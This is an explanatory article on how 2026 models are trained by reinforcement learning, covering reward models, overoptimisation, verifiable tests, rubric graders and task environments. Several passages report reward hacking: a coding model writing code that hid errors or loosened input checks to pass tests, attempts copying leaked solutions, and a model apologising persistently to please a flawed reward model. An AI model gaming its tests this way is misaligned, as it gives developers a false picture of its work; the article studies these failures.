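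Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a model nearly the same size as Pro, with about a trillion parameters and 35 billion in use per token. It was also pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code. But the engineers removed as much AI-generated text as they could find and used none that they had generated themselves. Mid-training added another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, with more weight on mathematics, science and code. These tokens included no purpose-written agent trajectories and no examples of a model reasoning to an answer.

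The team credits these stages with "broad predictive competence and knowledge", but reinforcement learning had to teach the model how to behave, how to carry out a long task and how much to think before answering. At first, the engineers put a few sentences before each problem, asking for a reasoning process and then an answer, and rewarded the attempts that reached a correct answer. They initially limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000.

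The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. OpenAI had suggested in 2022 that reinforcement learning mostly unlocks what a base model can already do. This model learned to reason at length without seeing another model do it, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning can contribute more. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can start from nothing, because the base model had already trained on textbooks and papers full of human reasoning, and Microsoft AI's engineers deliberately chose documents with careful analysis for mid-training. The base model also had to solve some of the problems by itself, or every group of attempts would have been useless for training.

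Microsoft AI used the standard formula, with division by the standard deviation, and larger groups. The model first makes 16 attempts at a problem, and goes on to a full group of 128 only if one to twelve of them succeed (between 5% and 80%). A second filter then keeps the group only if between 10% and 80% of its attempts succeeded. This saves computation on hopeless and trivial problems, but also discards tasks the model solves very rarely, whereas Xiaomi would still use a single success in 16.

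The runs lasted thousands of steps, compared with Xiaomi's 30, though a step contained at most 12,000 attempts. Early runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the model. The engineers recovered by training a fresh mid-trained model to imitate about a million successful attempts from the failed run. They used the same method to move to a better base model. This passed skills learned by trial and error from one model to the next. Cotra expected real development to differ from Alex's single giant run in roughly this way.

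In another respect, Microsoft AI's project is further from Alex than Xiaomi's is. Its engineers trained three specialists: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. They then trained a single model on the specialists' best attempts and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning. The software specialist also practised science and mathematics problems, which made its training more stable and improved its work on multi-step tasks. Practising software tasks neither improved nor worsened answers to science questions.

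Only the third specialist learned directly from human opinion, through a reward model whose scores were combined with those from AI judges and automatic checks. The reward for mathematics and software came mainly from known answers and tests.

### How close these runs come to Alex's

All three start with prediction, move on to trial and error, and end with one general model. They differ most in who or what decides the reward and in how the model learns to do research.

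| | Alex | MiMo-V2.6 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of text, video and other data | Text, images, video and audio; 30 trillion tokens (Pro) or 48 trillion (Flash) | Mostly code and other text; 30 trillion tokens |
| Preparation for reinforcement learning | Imitation of people using computers | Agent trajectories, then a short round of worked examples | More mathematics, science and code, but no examples of model reasoning |
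| How it acts | Keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks | Mostly written commands and calls to software tools | Written answers, commands and calls to software tools |
| Division of the tasks | One model practises everything | One model practises everything; specialist teachers add to it afterwards | Three specialists, merged into one model |
| Main source of reward | Human judgement combined with measurements | Tests, fixed rules and AI graders | Known answers and tests; human preferences and AI judges for helpfulness |
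| Credit for earlier steps | Discounted sum of rewards in the episode | Equal credit for every token, apart from penalties for detected errors | Equal credit for every token |
| Longest attempts | A whole research project | Up to a million tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens of output |
| Training for research | Practice, with rewards for results | Distillation from specialist teachers | Practice on science questions with known answers |

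## Where the rewards come from

In 2026, rewards come from reward models trained on people's choices, programs that check results, and AI models that grade work against written criteria. A single training run can use all three, because they suit different kinds of work and fail in different ways.

### Human comparisons

Reward models for text usually rely on the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to their robot clips. It is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, it can be written as

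P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This version shows that only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 1 again gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

During training, the reward model's error on each human choice is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. The error is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to train on, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

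Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the ranked answers came from the model before reinforcement learning. So even in 2022, a reward model graded the attempts InstructGPT learned from, and many of those attempts differed from the answers people had ranked.

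The penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to limit that difference. Training maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

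Suppose the starting model writes a plain answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and the detailed answer scores 2 points higher. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, training should raise the detailed answer's share to 45%. With β = 0.5 the share would be 86%, and with β = 2 it would be 23%. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero, however well it scores. The penalty therefore keeps the model away from strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, but also from behaviour that is both new and good. The objective Xiaomi published for MiMo-V2.6 has no such penalty.

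### What happens when training pushes too hard

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training can concentrate on answers whose scores are much too high, turning small errors in the data into large errors in behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model then apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

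Measuring this effect with real people would take an enormous number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model while tracking what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

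R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and training past that point makes the answers worse.

Part of the effect is simple. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, the fraction of an apparent gain that is real is

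Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. But Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall with more optimisation, whereas on this account it would always rise a little. Some errors must therefore get worse as the model's outputs become less familiar, as with the apologies.

More comparisons and larger reward models helped, though the reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The drift penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

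*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem, following the same curve, in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, but each round helps less than the last. They can also combine several reward models, which *PIRA* (2025) describes as only a partial defence.

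Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much the amount of human data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality over the starting model can be at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles the one for the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1% and K is large, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million raise the limit to only 4.5σ.

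Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best true score they reached grew roughly as predicted. They again used a large reward model in place of people, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers instead of training a language model. If the pattern holds for human judges, buying more comparisons is a poor way to make a model much more capable, and developers have good reason to look for other rewards.

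### Tests and known answers

A verifiable reward needs a task with a definite check. Software compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs the model's program through a set of tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. There is no learned estimate of human taste for the model to exploit, and the check is easy to repeat. But someone has to write the check, and it can be wrong.

Software tests can miss a requirement of the task, reject a correct program because it differs from the reference solution, or give different results on different runs. To catch the first two faults, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the attempts, and compared its verdicts with the test results. Xiaomi marked a task for review if the two disagreed. To catch the third, the engineers ran the tests eight times before and after applying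 a known repair, where they had one, and required the same outcomes every time.

Cybersecurity tasks show how much the choice of check matters. Xiaomi's model has to find an input that triggers a particular flaw in a program. Rewarding any crash would be too generous, because a complex program can crash in dozens of other ways. An existing benchmark accepts an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. That check fails if the repair was incomplete or if the programmers changed something else at the same time. Xiaomi's check requires a crash of the right type in the right function. It uses simple text matching and gives the same result every time.

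Mathematics problems, spreadsheets with a correct total and database updates all allow checks of this kind. Policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology mostly do not, as Cold Takes points out, because the evidence leaves so much room for interpretation. Some fields include both kinds of task. Software can compare a copied web page with the original pixel by pixel, but it has no such standard for a new design. Barber and Denain interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. One researcher told them that many solutions to a programming task may pass the same tests, while some make better engineering decisions.

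### Rubrics and AI graders

When a task has no decisive check, developers can have another AI model judge the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version of this idea, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices help train a reward model. These principles are general, such as choosing the less harmful answer, whereas a rubric lists what a good answer to one specific question should contain.

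Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards for questions in medicine and science. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, and an AI judge decided whether an answer met each one. The reward was

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake counted for 0.9. Suppose that a medical answer names the right diagnosis (essential), leaves out a recommended test (important), explains a technical term (optional) and avoids a dangerous drug combination. Its reward is (1 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76. A verifiable reward is the special case with one item.

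A second version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. It worked better overall than the weighted sum. Compared with training on a judge's scores without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains for a small model with 7 billion parameters. The HealthBench gain may be overstated, because the AI model that gave the rewards in training also graded the final answers. The science test has known answers, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with the judge.

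A further experiment separated the value of the rubric from the value of having a good answer to compare with:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

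A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. AI wrote rubrics about as well as people did if it had a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", but it did worse because it missed what each question required.

Rubrics can help even where a test exists. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that penalise false reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

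### Comparing attempts within a group

Xiaomi combined tests with AI graders because two programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in quality. On some of the coding tasks that the model usually solves, an agent studied several earlier attempts and wrote a rubric for the task. During training, a grader used it to score each new attempt separately, and the reward was

test result × solution score × behaviour score

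The solution score rates the program, and the behaviour score rates how the model worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. An attempt that passes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns their product, 0.72. A failed attempt earns nothing, even if the program is well written.

On the other coding tasks, the grader saw all the attempts at a task together, provided that some had passed and some had failed. It could read the code, run more tests and rank the successful attempts by criteria such as precision and freedom from side effects. It could also cancel the reward of an attempt that had copied a leaked solution. The training software then moved credit from the weaker successes to the stronger ones. With 4 passes out of 16, as in the earlier bug example, the calculation could go as follows:

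| Attempts | Advantage from the tests | Quality factor | Advantage after grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean passes | +0.75 each | 1 | +1.00 each |
| Two clumsy passes | +0.75 each | 0.5 | +0.50 each |
| Twelve failures | −0.25 each | none | −0.25 each |

Multiplying by the quality factors alone would reduce the total credit for success from 3 to 2.25, so the software scales all four passes up by 3/2.25 to restore the total. Otherwise the penalties for failure would outweigh the credit for success, and the model's choices could become too random. In practice, Xiaomi also limits the scaling and re-centres the group on zero.

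Xiaomi compared smaller coding runs with and without this grading. Without it, the model's attempts quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and its pass rate stopped improving reliably. It also wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks on the input, apparently because this made it more likely to pass the tests. With grading, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and the changes to the code were smaller and easier to maintain. Xiaomi developed the method and ran this comparison on one model, but the result fits the usual weakness of tests, which reward only what their writers thought to check.

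### How much of the feedback is still human

Very little of the reward now comes from people scoring individual attempts. Barber and Denain report that the grader is typically a set of tests or a language model with a rubric. Companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell tasks and the environments in which models attempt them. People still compare answers where taste or tone matters, as they did for Microsoft AI's helpfulness specialist. Cursor's customers also give feedback by keeping or deleting code.

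Much of the human work now happens earlier, when people write tasks, choose principles, supply expert answers and decide what a rubric should cover. AI has begun to take over some of this work. Xiaomi's employees contributed real programming requests, but agents wrote the tests to go with them. Agents also wrote and revised the rubrics for Xiaomi's office tasks. The security tasks use flaws that people had confirmed by hand, but nobody had to judge the model's attempts to trigger them.

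Whether this is still HFDT depends on how one reads Cotra, who allowed for automated scores but called human judgments "central to training". A run that only checked mathematics answers against a key would be hard to call human feedback. Xiaomi's run is closer to her idea, because the company's engineers looked at high-scoring behaviour, decided that some of it was undesirable and changed the rewards. The run fits the broad definition if deciding what graders should reward counts as human feedback. But for most of the training, people no longer inspect the model's actions and rate them.

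### Can a model outgrow its graders?

People cannot reward better work if they cannot tell that it is better. Suppose a model writes 16 proposals for reforming a pension system, and one is better than the rest in ways no economist could recognise. If the graders give all 16 the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the best one. On this argument, human feedback might produce AI as good as the best experts, but it could not produce AI that is much better.

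The argument is strongest for errors that graders share. Random errors mainly slow learning, because a grader who picks the better of two answers 60% of the time still pushes the model in the right direction on average. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, true quality still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. But a shared false belief does not average out. In Cold Takes, Cotra imagined the medieval Catholic Church training Alex, with its brightest scholars setting the rewards. An answer that contradicted what they all believed about the solar system would score badly however many of them graded it.

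One reply is that checking is often easier than doing. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip even though they could not have written its movements themselves, because they could recognise a backflip. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found. So the limit depends on what graders can recognise, which may be far more than they can do. The reply is weaker for economic forecasts or policy proposals, where a persuasive argument can be wrong and experts disagree about which arguments are good.

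AI can also help with the grading. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by giving AI judges pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version. Rubrics made judges of every size better at picking the approved answer and helped the smallest most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less, which is a serious limitation for judging work beyond the level of experts, where nobody has a reference answer. The experiment shows that rubrics help a weak judge find faults in ordinary work, but it doesn't test whether the same judge could recognise work better than the approved answer.

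Xiaomi's run provides less direct evidence that a grader can be less capable than the model it trains. On office tasks, the AI grader was a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning. The model in training still improved on AutomationBench, a test of work across several business applications. The grader had rubrics, and programs checked facts such as database values, so its own judgment determined only part of the reward. Xiaomi did not report how much the model would have improved without those aids.

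The best way around the limit is to measure results. Developers can check whether an input crashes a program at the right place, even if no security expert understands how the model found it. Cotra expected the same of chip designs and scientific hypotheses, which engineers can build or test even if they couldn't have invented them. In such fields, the graders' skill need not limit the model if the measurement captures what people want. The results of pension reform may take decades to appear and have many causes, so the reward would still depend mostly on what the graders find convincing.

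## Where the training tasks come from

Cotra's recipe needs both tasks and a way to grade them, and she worried that hard, varied tasks might run short. Pretraining could use text already on the internet. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that reinforcement learning had no equivalent, so companies have had to build most of the tasks from scratch.

### Environments and tasks

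Barber and Denain use "environment" to mean the actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files, installed programs or a simulated website. A task is an instruction plus a grader. The boundary between the two is loose, and companies often sell them together.

One of Xiaomi's coding tasks is to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When several charts share an axis, a programmer can hide the duplicate tick marks and labels, but clearing a chart made the hidden ones reappear. The environment contains a saved version of Matplotlib's code from before its developers fixed the bug. The model can read and edit the files and run commands. The instruction describes the bug, and the model has to find the cause and fix it.

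The grader for a task like this checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still pass, in case the repair broke something else. Xiaomi's engineers also delete all later commits from the project's history and block network access, because the real repair is public and the model could otherwise copy it.

A coding environment often serves a single task, since loading another version of a project takes little work. A replica of a spreadsheet program takes much more work to build but can support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region. In a replica of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates.

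### What tasks cost

For a study published in January 2026, Barber and Denain spoke or corresponded with 18 people at companies that build environments and at AI developers of various sizes. The interviewees said that mathematics and programming came first and that programming is still in great demand. Mathematics may be shrinking, partly because mathematical skill carries over less well to other work. The fastest growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and preparing slides, and buyers increasingly want longer tasks that involve several programs.

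Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex programming task can cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel put a replica of an ordinary website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

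The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all of that went on individual tasks at the usual prices, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. That spending would still be small compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. So money does not seem to limit the supply of tasks.

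The interviewees were more worried about quality. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A company has to make sure a contractor has verified a solution and not just asked a language model for one. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many website replicas are full of bugs because their builders let AI write the code and did little else. Some of the interviewees sell carefully made environments and benefit if buyers believe quality is scarce, but the researchers who buy environments made the same complaint.

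### Choosing the right difficulty

A task teaches nothing if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, uses a simple formula to show what happens between those extremes. If the model passes with probability p, the variance of its reward is

p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2% it is only about 0.02.

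Even so, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a pass rate of 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success, and a group of 16 has a 28% chance. A developer that uses small groups therefore needs easier tasks or must throw away more of its computation.

A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible for anyone, perhaps because the instruction leaves out a necessary fact. One founder would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. Some developers may still want to include a few tasks with a pass rate of zero, because the model may be able to learn them after practising on easier ones.

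At the easier end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. By Zhang's formula, the variance at that pass rate is 0.21, close to the maximum, so the task still provides a training signal. But the model can improve by at most 30 percentage points on that task, and a harder one may leave more room for improvement.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to a task's value for training. Zhang cites SWE-smith, a project that generates programming tasks, where difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much training on it helped. The right difficulty also changes as the model learns, so a developer cannot use the same collection of tasks indefinitely.

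### Do cheap tasks waste computation?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should pay more per task. They compared the price of a task with the price of the computation a model spends practising on it. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens within a year, assumed 64 attempts per task, and used the $15 per million tokens that customers then paid for the output of Grok 4, xAI's model:

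500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a developer uses the task five times across its experiments and final runs, it spends $2,400 training on it. Buying a bad task for $100 to save money would then make little sense, because training on it would cost 24 times as much. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move from mass-produced tasks to ones handmade by full-time experts.

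The three wrote this for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such environments, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their calculation is easy to check against a later run by Xiaomi, though, in which attempts were much shorter and the model made only 16 per task. At an estimated cost of about $3.50 per attempt, using a task once cost about $55 for the larger model, and using it five times would cost about $275. A $2,000 task would then cost about seven times as much as the computation spent on it. A developer whose model makes longer attempts, and more of them per task, could come much closer to Mechanize's figure, but the companies most likely to do this do not publish their costs.

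Another assumption behind the argument is that cheap tasks are usually bad. This was more plausible when the alternative to an expert was a hurried contractor or a simple template-filling program, but AI agents can now build a task, attempt it and fix its faults.

### Generating tasks automatically

The most direct method is to look for tasks in work that people have already done. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, began as 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 30,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its makers kept changes that the project's maintainers had accepted, that came with a clear description of the problem, and that added or changed tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. Software then ran the tests with and without the original programmer's fix.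 This process left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number.

The makers of SWE-smith get more tasks from each project by breaking working code. A language model may introduce a subtle error, or a simple program may remove a loop or swap the two branches of a condition. The change becomes a task if at least one existing test now fails. The original code serves as the solution, so nobody has to write one. The developers of Alibaba's coding model used both methods, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that damage a computer's configuration so that another agent can practise repairing it.

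Xiaomi's pipeline for MiMo-V2.6 uses language models and agents to create training tasks. Some coding tasks come from pull requests, and if the original description lacks detail, a language model writes a new one without giving away the solution. For other tasks, agents pick a function of an existing program, describe what it does from the outside, and ask the model being trained to build it. To make long tasks, agents keep adding requirements and connections between parts of a program, and write tests for the result. Xiaomi also used tasks from public collections and commercial suppliers.

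Training on office tasks requires an invented workplace. A planning agent decides which files, databases and programs a scenario should contain, using web searches to keep it realistic. Other agents create them in parallel, including local imitations of commercial software that can be reset after every attempt. A reviewer then checks whether names, figures and dates agree across the files. Once the workplace is finished, an agent explores it and writes tasks that suit it. Xiaomi made thousands of environments this way.

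*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a repair cycle that DeepSeek's engineers added. After one agent has built a task, several others attempt it. An inspector then checks the task and the attempts for factual mistakes, tests that do not match the instructions, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent corrects the task, changing the scoring where it is too easy or too hard, and the task goes through inspection again. Some of the tasks for general agents start from failures that DeepSeek's employees have reported, which ties them to work that people wanted done.

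Many generated tasks still have to be discarded. In Endless Terminals, a project Zhang describes, a strong model attempted each generated task 16 times, and the researchers kept only the tasks it solved at least once. This removed about half of the tasks that had working environments.

### How many tasks there are

Several developers and research groups have published counts of their training tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives counts for three kinds of agent work, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives them for the general tasks of an earlier Xiaomi model. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes environments built around generated databases. The tasks in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) involve typing commands into a computer, and *Tev* (2026) covers longer technical work in seven fields.

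| Source | Number of tasks | How the developers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, programming | 24,667 | From real projects on GitHub |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, web search | 50,275 | Agents wrote questions for real search tools |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general | 4,417 | Agents built 1,827 environments and wrote the tasks |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, general | 50,000 | Generated tasks in generated environments |
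| *Agent World Model* | 10,000 | Generated tasks in 1,000 generated environments |
| *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* | 37,484 | Generated over 15 rounds |
| *Tev* | 1,170 environments | Generated backwards from a known answer |

Xiaomi's 2026 run had room for about 47,000 tasks in its 30 steps, not counting those that the software filtered out. DeepSeek's late-2025 collection already held more than 79,000. Developers can therefore supply the number of tasks a large run needs, at least for computer work that software or another model can grade.

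Variety is harder to judge. *Agent-World* (2026) uses agents to build environments from material on the web and sorts them under more than 2,000 narrow labels. But Zhang counts only about five basic kinds of environment in this research: command lines, code repositories, databases with tools, customer service under written rules, and a mixed group of broader simulations. A model that updates a hotel's database and then a hospital's may be practising much the same skill, even though the subjects differ. Adding environments of a familiar kind also helps less and less. Zhang reports that Agent-World's average score roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off.

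### What is still scarce

The tasks in these collections are all far smaller than the research projects Cotra imagined for Alex. *Tev* calls its tasks long-horizon, and a leading AI agent takes a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt, about six times as long as in the slowest earlier collection in the comparison. An agent can do in 12 minutes what takes a person much longer, but a month of research also involves waiting for results and changing direction when they disappoint.

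Longer tasks add expenses and delays that better software does not easily remove. If an expert has to do a month-long project to confirm that it is possible, the developer pays for a month of the expert's time. If each attempt takes the model a week, the developer waits a week for the first reward, even if many attempts run in parallel. Developers also have to pay for materials and equipment for laboratory work.

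*Micius-Flash* (2026) reports that training data for scientific and industrial work is scarce even at smaller scales. Its developers, who wanted a model for engineering, asked experts to review real work situations from the semiconductor industry, and agents then turned these into environments and multi-step tasks. The same pipeline also produced useful data for game development. Agents can therefore multiply the work of a few experts, but this pipeline still needed people who knew the daily work of semiconductor engineers.

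In subjects such as economic policy, the problem is different because tasks are easy to pose but success is hard to check. Zhang describes this as part of a trade-off, since tasks with easily checked answers often take careful work to construct. *QUEST* (2026) shows one way to make progress. It trained research agents entirely on tasks generated from trees of rubric items, and reports that the largest agent came close to or beat commercial agents on eight benchmarks. These agents find facts, cite sources and write reports, which is useful to a scientist but easier to grade than a new theory.

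### Can a model write tasks for its successor?

Models already do much of this work. DeepSeek's engineers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write search questions and set up coding environments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that the developers of another agent model had their own model lead the building of its coding environments, while an AI judge rejected weak tests and sent faulty tasks for repair. In the 15-round project, a 27-billion-parameter model passed more and more of the checks as it trained on the generated tasks. This shows that the model could learn the tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they were useful, because scores on generated tasks can rise while scores on tests written by people barely move. Zhang also warns that researchers seldom check closely whether generated tasks resemble the benchmarks they later use.

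If a task has to be one that an existing model can solve, as in Endless Terminals, current models limit how hard the next generation's training tasks can be. But a task's author does not always need to be able to solve it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, even though recovering them from the product is hard. The generator in *Tev* similarly starts with a situation that has a known correct answer and then derives the task from it. Its developers can raise the difficulty in steps and still check the answer exactly. Planting a bug in working code has the same advantage.

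This lets models set problems beyond their own ability, as long as there is an answer to hide. An open scientific question has no known answer. An agent could still write the question and prepare the data, but the reward would have to come from an experiment or from the judgment of people who do not know the answer either.

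## Whether training on many tasks produces general competence

No collection of training tasks can contain the discoveries that Alex would have to make, so practice on bug reports, spreadsheets and mathematics problems has to improve its work on kinds of problems it was not trained on. Cotra's argument for expecting this comes from a common explanation of why language models can handle unfamiliar requests.

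### From many tasks to deeper principles

A network that has to predict only the wedding announcements in the *New York Times* may do well by memorising every sentence it has seen, because the announcements are so alike. A network that has to predict many kinds of text, but only moderately well, can rely on crude statistics, such as which words often appear together. Neither method works for predicting many kinds of text very accurately, because there is too much to memorise and the statistics are too crude.

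Training should push the network to learn general principles, such as how objects behave, what causes what, and why people act as they do. If a character in a story drops a glass on a stone floor, a network that has learned how glass behaves can predict what comes next without having read that story. The same knowledge helps with accident reports and repair manuals. Unlike memorised sentences, it also helps in situations the training data doesn't cover.

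Cotra contrasted GPT-3, which handled new instructions fairly sensibly, with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The two game-playing programs each played far more games than any person could and arguably memorised a great many sequences of moves. She expected Alex to be more adaptable than GPT-3 because it would be more powerful and trained to higher accuracy on harder material. Reinforcement learning on many hard tasks would then favour skills useful in as many situations as possible.

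The argument is weakest where it moves from the failure of memorising and crude statistics to general principles. A network could also learn a separate set of tricks for each field. Suppose that storing one answer takes 1 unit of its capacity, tricks for one field take 1,000 units, and a general skill takes 20,000 units plus 200 for each field in which the network applies it:

| Training tasks | Memorising every answer | Separate tricks for each field | General skill |
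|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in 1 field | 100 | 1,000 | 20,200 |
| 100,000 tasks in 10 fields | 100,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 tasks in 100 fields | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

The simplest solution is memorising in the top row, tricks in the middle row and the general skill only in the bottom row. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the number of different fields may matter more than the number of tasks. A model in the middle row would do well at everything it had practised but could still fail in an eleventh field. Training also may not find the simplest solution, because it changes the network in small steps, and tricks that raise the score early may stay.

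It is also uncertain how well the argument carries over from prediction to reinforcement learning. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens and corrects the network at every one, whereas Xiaomi's run had room for about 47,000 tasks. A network with a trillion parameters could probably store the answers to all of them, and the main obstacle is that it doesn't see each task often enough.

### New tasks and new rules

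*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the useful kind of variety in training is variety in the rules under which the agent acts. For example, an agent that books flights on one website becomes more reliable by repeating the same bookings, and it can handle more requests after training on new dates and destinations. But only a website with different buttons, error messages or booking rules forces it to find out how an unfamiliar site works.

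The position paper *Scalable Environments* counts two environments with different code as the same if an agent could not tell them apart by acting in them. On this view, the task collections of 2026 are less varied than their size suggests, since most of their tasks belong to about five basic kinds of environment. The paper includes no new experiment, so its main claim is a hypothesis that others would have to test.

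*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this question by keeping the tasks the same and varying the harness around the agent. The researchers made three versions each of the instructions, the tools, the feedback from the tools, the handling of earlier history, and the working procedure. In one version, for example, the tools have meaningless names and some of them do nothing. From the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, the researchers chose 18 for training so that every pairing of versions from two different parts occurred exactly twice.

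Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 13,500 general computer tasks. They then tested it on new tasks in 18 combinations not used in training and in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which they had also excluded from training. Its average score was 21.9% before training, 29.8% after training in a single harness and 39.0% after training in 18 harnesses.

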